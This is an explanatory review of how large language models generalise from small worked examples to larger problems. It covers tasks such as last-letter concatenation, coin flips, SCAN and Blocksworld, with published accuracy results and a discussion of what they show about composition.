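# Easy-to-Hard Compositional Generalisation in Large Language Models

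## How does an easy-to-hard test work, and why is it a test of composition?

Easy-to-hard generalisation is the ability to solve problems larger or harder than those a learner has practised on. A child who can add two-digit numbers with a carry can also add nine-digit numbers, though slowly and perhaps with a mistake, because the procedure is the same. Since 2022 researchers have tested large language models for this ability. They show a model a few small problems with their solutions, pose larger problems of the same kind, and record how accuracy changes as the problems grow. Most of the problems are simple, such as joining the last letters of several words or tracking whether a coin is heads up. They separate the ability to perform a step from the ability to combine many steps, which most exam questions test together. Compositional generalisation means solving new problems by combining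 known parts in new ways, or more times than before.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text from a very large body of writing, in a stage called pretraining. A user supplies some text, the prompt, and the model continues it. If the prompt contains a few solved examples, called exemplars, followed by an unsolved question, the model usually continues with an answer in the same style. Picking up a task from the prompt in this way, without any change to the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), is called in-context learning. In direct prompting, each exemplar contains only a question and its answer. Exemplars can also include intermediate steps, written out before the answer. These steps are called a chain of thought, and a fixed, terse format for them is called a scratchpad.

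### One test, worked through

The design comes from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In one task, the model must join the last letters of the words in a name. They wrote four exemplars, all with two-word names: "Elon Musk" gives "nk", "Larry Page" gives "ye", "Sergey Brin" gives "yn" and "Bill Gates" gives "ls". Each exemplar repeats the instruction, then works through the name one word at a time before giving the joined pair as the answer.

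Suppose the list after those exemplars has four words, "gratified, contract, fortitude, blew", and the rule stays the same. A model that follows the exemplars will write that "gratified" ends in d, "contract" in t, "fortitude" in e and "blew" in w, then join the letters into "dtew". It has to find and join four last letters, whereas each exemplar shows how to do this with only two.

The list is a real test item from *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022), where an OpenAI model of the time answered "dte". The usual score is exact match, which requires the answer to be identical to the correct string, so getting three letters out of four scores zero. Another of their lists, "hollow, supplies, function, gorgeous", should give "wsns", and the model's answer of "wsnss" also scored zero. Exact match suits these tasks because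 a short program can compute the one right answer, so no judge has to decide whether an answer is close enough. It becomes harsher as problems grow, since a twelve-letter answer has six times as many letters to get wrong as a two-letter one.

Experimenters then repeat the test at many sizes. Zhou and colleagues built 500 lists for each length tested, from four words to twelve, drawing the words at random from a Wiktionary frequency list. With 500 lists, chance moves a score by at most four or five percentage points, which is small compared with the differences being studied. Plotting the share of correct answers against the number of words gives a curve. If the curve stays flat, the procedure carries over to lengths the exemplars didn't show, but if it starts high and falls, the procedure carries over only partly.

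The lengths in the exemplars are the seen sizes, and anything longer is a larger size, which many papers call out-of-distribution. Wei and colleagues scored both, using an "in-domain" test with the same number of steps as the exemplars and an "out-of-domain" test with three and four words. The in-domain score is a control, because if a model fails on two words after seeing four two-word exemplars, its score on four words is not evidence about generalisation.

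Four exemplars with two words each do not determine the rule, because "take the last letters of the first and the final word" fits all of them equally well and would turn the four-word list into "dw". Wei and colleagues remove this ambiguity by stating the instruction in words inside every question. Zhou and colleagues give the model only the lists, and remove the ambiguity by adding a three-word exemplar in which "think, machine, learning" gives "keg".

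### The other recurring tasks

In the coin-flip task, a coin starts heads up, and the question lists people who each either flip it or leave it alone. The model must answer whether the coin is still heads up. Wei and colleagues used eight exemplars with two people each, and tested with three and four people. The task is a version of an older problem called parity, which is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd or even number of 1s. Each flip is a 1, and each person who leaves the coin alone is a 0. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used both versions, with strings of up to 40 bits and stories of up to 20 people. Because there are only two possible answers, guessing gets about half the questions right, and two mistakes in one solution can cancel out and leave a correct answer. A score of 50 per cent on coin flips is therefore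 no better than guessing, whereas on last letters it would be respectable.

The size of a multi-digit addition problem is measured by its number of digits. To add 182 and 376, one works from the right: 2 + 6 is 8 with no carry, 8 + 7 is 15, so one writes 5 and carries 1, and 1 + 3 + 1 is 5, which gives 558. Each column needs the same operation, so adding two *n*-digit numbers takes *n* of them. Long multiplication grows faster because every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other. Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022) point out in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* that the number of steps there rises with *n*². Going from two digits to four doubles the work of an addition but quadruples the one-digit products in a multiplication, from 4 to 16. An extra digit therefore adds a different amount of difficulty in each task, so their curves are not directly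 comparable by digit count.

SCAN is the oldest of these tests. Lake and Baroni (2017) built it in *Generalization without Systematicity* to test recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and were then the leading method in machine translation. The network receives a command in simple English and must output the matching actions. "Jump left" becomes a left turn followed by a jump. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat a command, "opposite" turns the agent to face backwards first, "around" makes it perform the action after each of four quarter turns, and "and" and "after" join two commands. The commands use a vocabulary of 13 words, and the output uses 6 actions. The grammar has no recursion, so it yields a finite set of 20,910 commands.

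Lake and Baroni divided this set in several ways, including the length split, which is the one that matters for easy-to-hard work. It trains networks on all 16,990 commands that need up to 22 actions and tests them on the remaining 3,920, which need between 24 and 48. One test command is "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice", which takes 25 actions, sixteen for the first half and nine for the second. In 2017 their best networks reached 99.8 per cent accuracy when the commands were split at random, and 20.8 per cent on the length split. Lake and Baroni considered the test fair because anyone who can walk around, can jump, and understands "and" can walk around and jump when first asked.

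### Why a larger problem tests composition

A skill is a single reusable operation, such as taking a word's last letter, turning a coin over, or adding two digits and a carry. A task's rule determines how its skills are combined. When a last-letter task grows from two words to twelve, the skills and the rule stay the same. Only the number of times the skills are applied changes, or in some tasks their arrangement. Researchers therefore treat size as a stand-in for composition. An olympiad problem, by contrast, might be harder than a textbook exercise because it needs an idea the solver lacks, so a failure on it could have many causes. If a model takes the last letter of a single word correctly nearly every time, its mistakes on twelve words must come from something other than a lack of that skill.

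A model that fails on longer problems may not be failing at composition in the strict sense. A longer problem is also a longer text, and a network can fail on it for reasons that have little to do with combining steps, such as too little training on relating words that are far apart. Anil and colleagues tried to remove these effects. In one version of parity, they fixed every string at 30 bits and varied only the number of 1s. In another, they padded the strings and their scratchpads with dummy symbols to the same length. Most easy-to-hard experiments include no such control.

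The argument that the skills stay the same also becomes weaker as the tasks come closer to ordinary reasoning. Zhou and colleagues applied their least-to-most method to school mathematics problems as well, measuring difficulty by the number of solution steps. A six-step word problem has a longer story than a two-step one, and may require knowledge that the two-step exemplar did not. SCAN's length split has a milder form of the same problem. The 25-action command above is longer than anything in the training set, and it also joins an "around … twice" phrase to an "opposite … thrice" phrase, a pairing the training set never contains.

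Philosophers argued over this ability long before language models existed. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn gave two arguments that minds work on structured symbols and cannot, at the level psychology describes, be neural networks. The argument from productivity starts from the idea that a finite knowledge of English covers an unlimited number of sentences, just as knowing how to add covers an unlimited number of sums. The argument from systematicity starts from the observation that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) turned these ideas into separate tests for networks. Its systematicity test combines words that never occurred together in training, and its productivity test uses sequences longer than any in training. Easy-to-hard tests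 mostly measure productivity. Doing well on one kind of test does not show that a network would do well on the other. For example, the network in Lake and Baroni's *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) made errors on fewer than 1 per cent of SCAN's word-recombination problems, but that comparison did not test it on new sentence structures.

Researchers disagree about how much a good score would prove. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) argue in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that the 1988 challenge was to explain why minds are systematic, and that a network could behave systematically without explaining this. Bad scores can be disputed too. Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed people's trouble with long, nested sentences to limits of memory and attention rather than a lack of productivity, and noted that pencil and paper help.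 Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that the same defence may cover some of neural networks' failures on long sequences. Fodor and Pylyshyn had an answer to this defence for the networks of their day, which could not gain memory without changes to the network itself. Their answer seems weaker against a language model that writes out its steps, because the model can use the written text as pencil and paper until the text fills the context window (the most text a model can process at once).

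### Repeating, switching and merging

A dependency graph shows exactly how the steps of one solution are arranged. Each node is one use of a skill, and each arrow runs from a result to the step that needs it. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the skill at each node as a function *f*, which turns an input *x* into an output *z* = *f*(*x*). The input combines some local information from the question with the results of all the nodes that point to that node. In the paper's example, the model must make a series of edits to a list. It starts with [1, 2, 3], inserts 4 at position 2 (counting from 0), deletes the item at position 0, and inserts 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. At the deletion node, the local information is "position 0", the incoming result is [1, 2, 4, 3], and the output is [2,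 4, 3].

If all three edits were insertions, the graph would be a chain that repeats one skill. Coin flips and column addition have this shape. The model must keep applying the same operation without losing the current state, since one early error spoils every later step. The edits above switch between insertion and deletion, so they form a chain with several skills, and each step must produce a state that the next, different operation can use. In a graph that merges branches, separate lines of work run in parallel and meet later. He and colleagues stress that the model must then retrieve a result from further back in its text, whereas in a chain it needs only the latest one. The steps of a chain can also be written in only one order, while a graph with branches allows several.

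Long multiplication merges branches even in its smallest cases. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses 7 × 49 as its example. A compact version of the graph for this problem starts from the digits 7, 4 and 9 and has six more nodes.

| Node | Operation | Draws on | Result | Longest path from a starting digit | Shortest path from a starting digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | one-digit product | 7 and 9 | 63 | 1 | 1 |
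| B | one-digit product | 7 and 4 | 28 | 1 | 1 |
| C | keep the last digit | A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| D | carry | A | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| E | add | B and D | 34 | 3 | 2 |
| F | join the digits | E and C | 343 | 4 | 3 |

Computing the products repeats one skill, the path from A to D to E to F switches between skills, and E and F merge branches. The model doesn't use the 3 at node C until it has computed the 34.

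Dziri and colleagues take two main measurements from such a graph. Reasoning depth is the length of the longest path from a starting point to any node, here 4, and represents the number of steps that must happen in sequence. Reasoning width represents the number of values a solver has to hold at the same time. As written, their formula finds each node's shortest distance from the starting points and returns the most common distance, but their stated purpose calls for the number of nodes at that distance, which is 3 in this graph. They also use average parallelism, the number of nodes divided by the depth, which is 9/4 = 2.25 here.

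A graph describes one procedure for solving a problem, and the same problem can have several. In the last-letter task, if a model writes down every last letter and then joins them all in one step, a longer list makes the graph wider but leaves its depth at 2. If the model instead adds each letter to a growing string, a list of twelve words gives a graph of depth 12, even though the list and the answer are the same. A problem's depth therefore depends on the procedure used to solve it, and nobody can be certain that a model uses the one in the experimenter's graph.

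### Size, length and depth can disagree

Experimenters have to choose how to measure difficulty, and the choice can reverse the order of two problems. In parity, a 30-bit string with three 1s counts as harder than a 20-bit string with fifteen 1s if difficulty is measured by length, but easier if it is measured by the number of 1s.

| Measure | 30 bits, three 1s | 20 bits, fifteen 1s |
|---|---|---|
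| Input length in bits | 30 | 20 |
| Solution length, one line per bit | 30 | 20 |
| Solution length, naming only those who flip | 3 | 15 |
| Number of times the state changes | 3 | 15 |
| Graph depth when bits combine in pairs, then pairs of pairs | 5 | 5 |

The 30-bit string is harder when difficulty is measured by input length, but much easier when it is measured by changes of state. The two strings are equally hard for a solver that combines neighbouring bits in pairs and then combines the results, since each needs five rounds. The ranking by solution length depends on the format of the exemplars. For the coin story, Anil and colleagues write a line for each person and record the state of the coin after every line. The exemplars of Wei and colleagues name the people who flipped the coin, count them, and check whether the count is odd or even.

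Anil and colleagues propose defining a problem's length, across tasks, as the number of changes applied to a starting state. For transformers, the network design behind current language models, this predicted success on parity better than the number of bits did. Models fine-tuned (trained further) on 30-bit strings with 10 to 20 ones did no better than guessing on 30-bit strings with other numbers of ones. On short computer programs, too, depth of dependency predicted success better than the number of lines. A thirty-line program is easy if the variable in question depends on only two of the lines.

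The other tasks have mismatches too. He and colleagues separate the size of a list from the number of edits, which they call the horizon. One insertion into a list of thirty numbers has a large input and a horizon of 1. Lake and Baroni ranked SCAN commands by the number of actions in the output because the number of words hardly varies, with no command longer than nine words. As a result, the length split puts "jump around left twice" (16 actions) in the training set and "jump around left thrice" (24 actions) in the test set. The two commands have the same structure and depth, but the second is classed as harder because the network has to repeat a familiar phrase once more than it did in training.

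### What counts as unseen

Lake and Baroni's 2017 networks began with random weights and learned only from SCAN commands, so a sequence of 25 actions was longer than any they had seen. A language model, by contrast, takes the test after pretraining on trillions of words and word fragments. That text is bound to contain long sums and long lists, and it may contain the tests themselves. Lake and Baroni had posted SCAN publicly online years before Zhou and colleagues tried its commands on a language model with 14 exemplars.

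Researchers who use prompts therefore define seen sizes by the prompt. In the addition experiments of Zhou, Nova and their co-workers, the prompt contains three examples with answers of at most five digits. Questions with answers up to that length count as in-distribution, and questions with longer answers count as out-of-distribution. They tested up to 19 digits, beyond which the model began to run out of room for its written steps. The model had presumably seen six-digit sums in training, so "unseen" here can only mean longer than the examples in the prompt.

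A test problem is nearly always new to the model, even when the model has seen problems of that size. Zhou and colleagues drew the words for their last-letter tests from a list of 10,000, which allows 10⁴⁸ different lists of twelve words, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. Pretraining may well have taught it the skills, and perhaps parts of the procedure. Wei and colleagues chose last letters because first letters were too easy. GPT-3, a model from 2020, joined the first letters correctly for nine of ten common names without any written steps.

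Because pretraining text may already contain longer cases, success on larger sizes is harder to interpret than failure. A model that adds twelve-digit numbers after exemplars with five digits may have extended the procedure in the exemplars or relied on patterns learned in pretraining, and the accuracy curve would look the same either way. Anil and colleagues cite earlier work by Razeghi and others, who found that models calculate more accurately with numbers that occur more often in their training data, as one would expect if the models relied partly on recall. When accuracy falls, any longer cases in the pretraining text were not enough to prevent it.

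## How far do ordinary worked examples carry to larger problems?

Wei and colleagues ran the first test of this kind in 2022. Their exemplars had two words or two coin-flippers, and their questions had three or four. They tested nine models from three Google families, ranging from 420 million to 540 billion parameters. They tested each model with direct prompting and again with a chain of thought in every exemplar. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the nine models.

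| Model | Prompt | Letters, 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | Coin, 2 people | 3 people | 4 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | direct | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 47.3 | 50.9 |
| PaLM 8B | chain of thought | 18.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 74.4 | 57.1 | 51.8 |
| PaLM 62B | direct | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.4 | 43.9 | 38.3 |
| PaLM 62B | chain of thought | 85.0 | 59.6 | 13.4 | 96.8 | 91.0 | 72.4 |
| LaMDA 137B | direct | 5.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.0 | 50.7 | 49.1 |
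| LaMDA 137B | chain of thought | 77.5 | 34.4 | 13.5 | 99.6 | 91.0 | 74.5 |
| PaLM 540B | direct | 7.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 98.1 | 49.3 | 54.8 |
| PaLM 540B | chain of thought | 99.4 | 94.8 | 63.0 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 90.2 |

Direct prompting failed on last letters even at the seen size, so we can't judge generalisation from its zeros on longer lists. The coin-flip results are more informative. With direct prompting, PaLM 540B got 98.1 per cent of the two-person stories right but only 49.3 per cent of the three-person stories, which is no better than guessing. Two people who each flip or don't flip make only four possible stories, and eight exemplars can cover all four. A model can therefore do well on two people by matching the story to an exemplar without tracking the coin, but this doesn't work for three people.

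With a chain of thought, the same model reached 90.2 per cent on four people and 63.0 per cent on four words. Wei and colleagues concluded that chains of thought help large enough models to solve longer problems than the exemplars show. Their scores support this, but only for problems two steps longer. On last letters, if each word carried the same small chance of a mistake, a model that gets 99.4 per cent of two-word lists right would get about 98.8 per cent of four-word lists right, far more than 63.0 per cent. Either the longer list made each step harder, or PaLM sometimes did something other than work through the words one at a time. Partly in response to drops like this, Zhou and colleagues developed least-to-most prompting, which splits a problem into smaller ones.

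Wei and colleagues also tested whether the written steps themselves improved the scores. On two-word lists, LaMDA 137B scored 77.5 per cent with an ordinary chain of thought, 7.2 per cent when a row of dots replaced the steps in the exemplars, and zero when the steps came after the answer. Scores also depended on the wording of the steps. When three of the researchers each wrote their own chains of thought for the same exemplars, LaMDA's score on two-person coin flips ranged from 71.4 to 99.6 per cent. In another trial, two of them failed to write a chain of thought that got a model to reverse a five-item list, but a third wrote one that worked perfectly. A low score with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do the task.

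### Stacking blocks, from three to twenty

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested the same claim over a much longer range. Their main task was Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in research on automated planning. Blocks sit on a table, alone or in stacks, and a hand must rearrange them to match a goal, holding one block at a time and lifting only blocks with nothing on top. The solver writes a list of actions, and a program checks that every action obeys the rules and that the blocks end up in the right places. Any plan that passes counts as correct.

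For their central test, Stechly and colleagues used the easiest problems of this kind, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack in a stated order. To build A on B on C on D, the solver picks up C and puts it on D, then puts B on C, then A on B. A stack of *n* blocks takes 2(*n* − 1) actions, so three blocks need four and twenty need thirty-eight, but the solver repeats the same skill each time. The exemplars showed stacks of two and three blocks, and the test problems had between three and twenty.

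They wrote prompts that ranged from general advice to a recipe for this one type of problem. The table shows the percentage of correct plans over 261 test problems.

| Prompt | What it adds | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | Nothing beyond the rules and the problem | 19.1 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| Step by step | The sentence "let's think step by step" | 21.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
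| Progression proof | Exemplars that describe the blocks before and after each action and explain why the rules allow it | 15.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Universal algorithm | Exemplars that take every stack apart and then build the goal | 37.1 | 37.1 | 51.3 |
| Stacking prompt | Exemplars that build one stack from blocks already on the table | 40.6 | 24.5 | 59.3 |

GPT-4's accuracy rose from 3.8 per cent with no exemplars to 59.3 per cent with the stacking prompt, but it still fell quickly as the stacks grew. Accuracy fell in the same way with every model and every prompt, while a conventional planning program solved all the problems. A narrower prompt covered only goals in alphabetical order, where the next block is always the next letter. Chain of thought helped most with that prompt, and Stechly and colleagues concluded that it helps only when the exemplars and the question are nearly the same.

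The scores support this conclusion less firmly than the paper suggests. The universal algorithm applies to any Blocksworld problem, yet GPT-4 scored 51.3 per cent with it. Claude 3 Opus scored 37.1 per cent with it and 24.5 per cent with the narrower stacking prompt. The progression proof did badly, but it differs from the other prompts in how much writing it requires as well as in how general it is. The model must describe all the blocks before and after every action, which for a stack of twenty means seventy-six descriptions of twenty blocks each. Some of the failures may come from this copying. The test also has few problems of each size, with 261 spread over eighteen sizes, an average of fewer than fifteen per size.

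### Coin flips to thirty people, last letters to twenty words

Stechly and colleagues then built longer versions of the older tasks and gave them to GPT-4-Turbo, with at most three exemplars and forty problems at each size. Besides coin flips and last letters, they used nested arithmetic expressions such as 1 × (7 ÷ (5 ÷ (1 + (9 − 5)))), to be simplified from the inside out, with every intermediate result a whole number from 1 to 9. They also made two variants of the last-letter task. In one, the model gives the last vowel of each word. In the other, the letter it gives depends on the word's place in the list, so it takes letter one from word one, letter two from word two, and so on. The scores below are percentages averaged over all sizes.

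| Task | Sizes | Neither exemplars nor steps | "Step by step" only | Chain-of-thought exemplars | Exemplars with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 1–28 people | 56.4 | 95.7 | 98.9 | 96.8 |
| Last letters | 1–20 words | 10.0 | 52.5 | 51.1 | 48.2 |
| Last vowels | 1–20 words | 5.8 | – | 27.0 | – |
| *n*th letter of *n*th word | 1–20 words | 1.8 | – | 26.0 | – |
| Nested sums | 1–29 operations | 24.1 | 56.1 | 50.4 | – |
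| Nested sums, with a hint that all results have one digit | 1–29 operations | 45.6 | 42.8 | 69.3 | – |

Accuracy held up far better on coin flips than on any other task. GPT-4-Turbo made no mistakes with up to four people and occasional ones after that, and its accuracy first dropped below 90 per cent at 31 people. On last letters, accuracy fell steadily with length until it was no better than with direct prompting.

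The difference comes largely from how much work each extra item adds. The coin-flip solutions list and count only the people who flipped, so a story with thirty people requires listing and counting about fifteen names. Some errors also don't affect the score, because leaving out two names doesn't change the answer. If a flawed solution has an even chance of reaching the right answer, a score of 90 per cent means about a fifth of the solutions were flawed.

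In the last-letter task, the model has to find a letter in every word, so one mistake in twenty words makes the answer wrong. The exemplars also join all the letters in a single step at the end. That step joins two letters when there are two words and twenty when there are twenty, which is more than in any exemplar. Joining the letters therefore becomes harder as the problem grows, although the test treats it as a fixed skill.

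The wrong answers fit this explanation. Exact match scores a near miss the same as nonsense, so Stechly and colleagues also measured edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. For example, "dte" is one insertion away from "dtew". Chain-of-thought prompting kept the answers closer to the correct string even at lengths where exact-match accuracy had collapsed. The answers contained the right letters, but in the wrong order or the wrong number. Stechly and colleagues took this to mean that the exemplars had changed the style of the output without teaching the procedure. But a model that finds every letter and then makes mistakes when joining them would produce the same errors.

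The results for exemplars with mistakes are harder to interpret. The mistakes lowered GPT-4-Turbo's score by only about two points on coin flips and three on last letters, which suggests that it was not learning the method from the exemplars. Stechly and colleagues do not explain in their main text what the mistakes were, but in the coin-flip exemplars in their appendix, the reasoning correctly reaches "no" and the answer is then recorded as "yes". If those are the faulty exemplars, the model answered in line with the reasoning instead of copying the mistake. Zhou, Nova and their co-workers ran a related test on addition, with the mistakes inside the steps.

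### Did the models copy a pattern or follow a procedure?

Stechly and colleagues infer that the models matched surface patterns and did not learn a general procedure from the exemplars. The evidence for the second claim is stronger. On last letters and the plain nested sums, the sentence "let's think step by step" did slightly better than worked exemplars. GPT-4-Turbo must have known how to take a last letter before it saw the prompt, and the question spells out what to do. But on Blocksworld, GPT-4 scored 5.0 per cent with the same sentence and 59.3 per cent with the stacking prompt, so the exemplars supplied something that the model was not using without them.

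The claim about copying depends on what copying means. If it means only reproducing exemplars at the lengths seen, the models did more than copy, because they solved problems well beyond those lengths before they failed. The last-letters exemplars had one, two and three words, so a model that only copied could score at most 15 per cent over the twenty lengths, but GPT-4-Turbo scored 51.1 per cent. In the stacking test, only three-block problems matched a seen size, and they made up roughly an eighteenth of the sizes, yet GPT-4 solved more than half of all the problems.

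A model could also copy more loosely, repeating a line of the exemplar once for each new item and stopping when the items run out. It would then succeed on long, uniform lists and struggle whenever the form of the problem changed. It is hard to say how this differs from following a procedure. Stechly and colleagues describe their alphabetical stacking task as solvable by pattern matching, because the model just stacks the next letter and stops if there isn't one. But that is a loop with a stopping rule, and it works for a stack of any height. On this account, the model lacked a procedure general enough to cover other arrangements of blocks.

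The rival hypothesis is that a model follows the right procedure but makes occasional slips. If so, accuracy should fall gradually with problem size, wrong answers should be near misses, and repeated attempts should fail in different ways. All three happened. When Stechly and colleagues sampled five answers to each stacking problem and took the most common one, a method called self-consistency, GPT-4-Turbo's score with the stacking prompt fell from 40.6 to 24.5 per cent. For most problems all five answers were different, so there was no most common one. A model copying one wrong pattern should have repeated itself more often.

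Falling accuracy and near misses fit both hypotheses, so the most cited results from these tests don't distinguish between them. The letter variants come closer. GPT-4-Turbo's score halved when the task changed from last letters to last vowels or to the *n*th letter of the *n*th word, although the list and the joining step stayed the same. The drop could mean that the model relies on familiar patterns, or that finding the fifth letter of a word is a harder skill than finding the last. Stechly and colleagues did not test those skills separately, as they did for the nested sums, where GPT-4-Turbo got every individual operation right. In one of their sample responses, though, the model clearly failed to follow the procedure. Given the two words "Analy Daniel", a GPT-4 model took the first letter of the first word and the second letter of the second, which is the complete answer, then kept alternating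 between the words until it had six letters.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) have since looked for evidence inside the networks. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, they tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on seven tasks, including coin flips and last letters. Accuracy again fell as the problems grew. The mistakes were of only a few kinds, and in coin-flip stories with fifty actions, 78.6 per cent of the errors came from recalling the wrong name. The researchers then examined the attention heads, which carry information from earlier text to the current position. At the points where a model went wrong, they found signals for both the correct word and the wrong one. Switching off a single head that favoured the wrong word often restored the right answer. With perfect knowledge of where the errors lay, this raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B from 41.7 to 61.3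 per cent. So in many of the failures, the network had the right continuation available but produced a competing one. That supports the slips hypothesis for small models, although even perfect targeting left almost 40 per cent of the problems unsolved.

### Does the gap shrink as models grow?

Larger models do better on larger problems, but they also do better on small ones, so a fair comparison has to adjust for this. Hosseini, Vani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Compositional Generalization Gap of In-Context Learning*, used the relative generalisation gap, which is the share of a model's ordinary accuracy that disappears when the test problems differ from the exemplars:

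relative gap = (accuracy on familiar problems − accuracy on unfamiliar problems) ÷ accuracy on familiar problems

The gap is the fraction of its accuracy that a model loses when it moves from familiar to unfamiliar problems, so a model that scores 80 per cent on the first and 60 on the second has a gap of 0.25. In Wei's last-letter results with a chain of thought, the gap between two words and four is 0.99 for PaLM 8B, 0.84 for PaLM 62B and 0.37 for PaLM 540B. LaMDA 137B has a gap of 0.83, about the same as PaLM 62B, which is less than half its size, so the gap depends on more than the number of parameters.

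Hosseini and colleagues tested models on unfamiliar structures rather than larger problems. They used SCAN and two sets of questions that a model must turn into database queries, CFQ and GeoQuery. Each dataset was divided into two halves. In SCAN and CFQ, the halves contain the same words but combine them as differently as possible, and in GeoQuery they share no query templates. The researchers drew the exemplars from one half and the questions from either the same half or the other. They chose exemplars that together contained nearly all the words needed for the question and its answer, so missing vocabulary is unlikely to explain a failure.

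On GeoQuery, the gap shrank as models got larger in all four model families. There is much less evidence from CFQ and SCAN, because only OpenAI's two Codex models scored above 1 per cent on them. Going from one worked example to ten narrowed the Codex models' gap on CFQ and GeoQuery but widened it on SCAN. The relative gap can also mislead, because it was similar for both Codex models on SCAN even though the larger scored about 16 per cent on unfamiliar commands and the smaller about 2 per cent.

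A more recent study follows the effect of scale over much greater lengths. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five open models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. These are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Their tasks included parity and adding up a list of *n* numbers, with *n* from 2 to 500 and 100 problems at each size. The prompts contained no small exemplars, so this is a test of size and not of learning from easier cases. Laber and colleagues found that the chance of a correct answer follows an exponential decay:

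*p*(*n*) = *p*∞ + (*p*₀ − *p*∞) · e^(−*n*/ν)

Here *p*₀ is the accuracy the curve would have at size zero, *p*∞ is the floor it approaches on very long problems, and ν (the Greek letter nu) is the model's reach, the size *n* at which about 37 per cent of the accuracy above the floor remains. For addition, ν was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest, a roughly fourteenfold increase for forty-seven times the parameters. On this estimate, doubling a model's size multiplies its reach by about 1.6. Reach also grew more slowly than model size on parity and the other two tasks. Larger models in this family therefore handle longer problems, but they still fail when problems get long enough.

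### Are easier or harder exemplars more useful?

An easy-to-hard test assumes that small exemplars are the natural ones to provide because they take little effort to write. Whether they work better than large ones is a separate question. *NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) compares the two directly on a trip-planning task. In one problem, a traveller has 14 days for three cities and wants 7 days in Reykjavik, 4 in London and 5 in Bucharest, including a meeting with a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. Direct flights connect only Reykjavik with London and London with Bucharest. The stays add up to 16 days because each flight day counts for both cities. The only solution is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14.

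Zheng and colleagues gave models from 2024 five exemplars each, with either two cities fewer or two cities more than the question. The easier exemplars generally led to better scores, which Zheng and colleagues took as a sign that models had trouble using difficult demonstrations. However, the harder exemplars worked better for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash on questions with five to eight cities, so the effect of exemplar difficulty was not consistent across models.

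Neither kind of exemplar solved the larger problems. With five ordinary exemplars, all five models scored below 5 per cent on trips with ten cities. The task also grows differently from last letters. Three cities can be visited in 6 orders and ten cities in more than 3.6 million, so a larger trip may require a search through alternatives that a smaller one does not. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could read very long prompts, improved from 2.7 per cent with one exemplar to 39.9 per cent with 800, while GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash did best with 20 and then declined.

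### Which of the old gaps have closed?

The Blocksworld gap has closed. In 2024, GPT-4 struggled with stacks of fewer than twenty blocks, which need no more than 36 actions, even with exemplars written for that kind of problem. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) covers problems with 5 to 477 blocks. According to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched LAMA, a strong conventional planner, on the standard benchmarks in that study. They produced valid plans for as many as 477 blocks, with up to 1,194 actions.

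Smaller models still fall short when the rules are stricter. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini had to solve Blocksworld problems in the fewest possible actions. A planning system built around the model did no better than the model alone on problems that needed up to 8 actions, but had a 7 per cent advantage on those that needed 10 to 12.

The gap that Wei and colleagues measured on coin flips closed earlier. PaLM 540B got 90.2 per cent of four-person stories right in 2022, and GPT-4-Turbo got all of them right in 2024. Small models still do worse on longer problems, as Li and colleagues showed in 2026 with 10 to 50 actions. Their results are the most direct recent rerun of both coin flips and last letters, but they don't cover the largest models.

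Large models still fail similar tests when the sequences are long enough. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet on repetitive tasks with one right answer, such as replacing letters or doing many additions. The chance of getting a whole sequence right stayed high for short sequences but dropped sharply past a characteristic length.

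*Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) tests GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on a lookup task with few-shot exemplars. The last item of a sequence is a query, which the model must use to look something up in the rest. One version uses letters, to represent finding an item by its content, and the other uses numbers, to represent finding it by its position. With letters, every model stayed above 88 per cent accuracy at 32 items and above 65 per cent at 100. With numbers, every model was below 50 per cent at 32 items and below 10 per cent at 100. Both versions need only a single lookup, so the number of steps cannot explain the drop.

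## Does it help to show how a problem splits into smaller ones?

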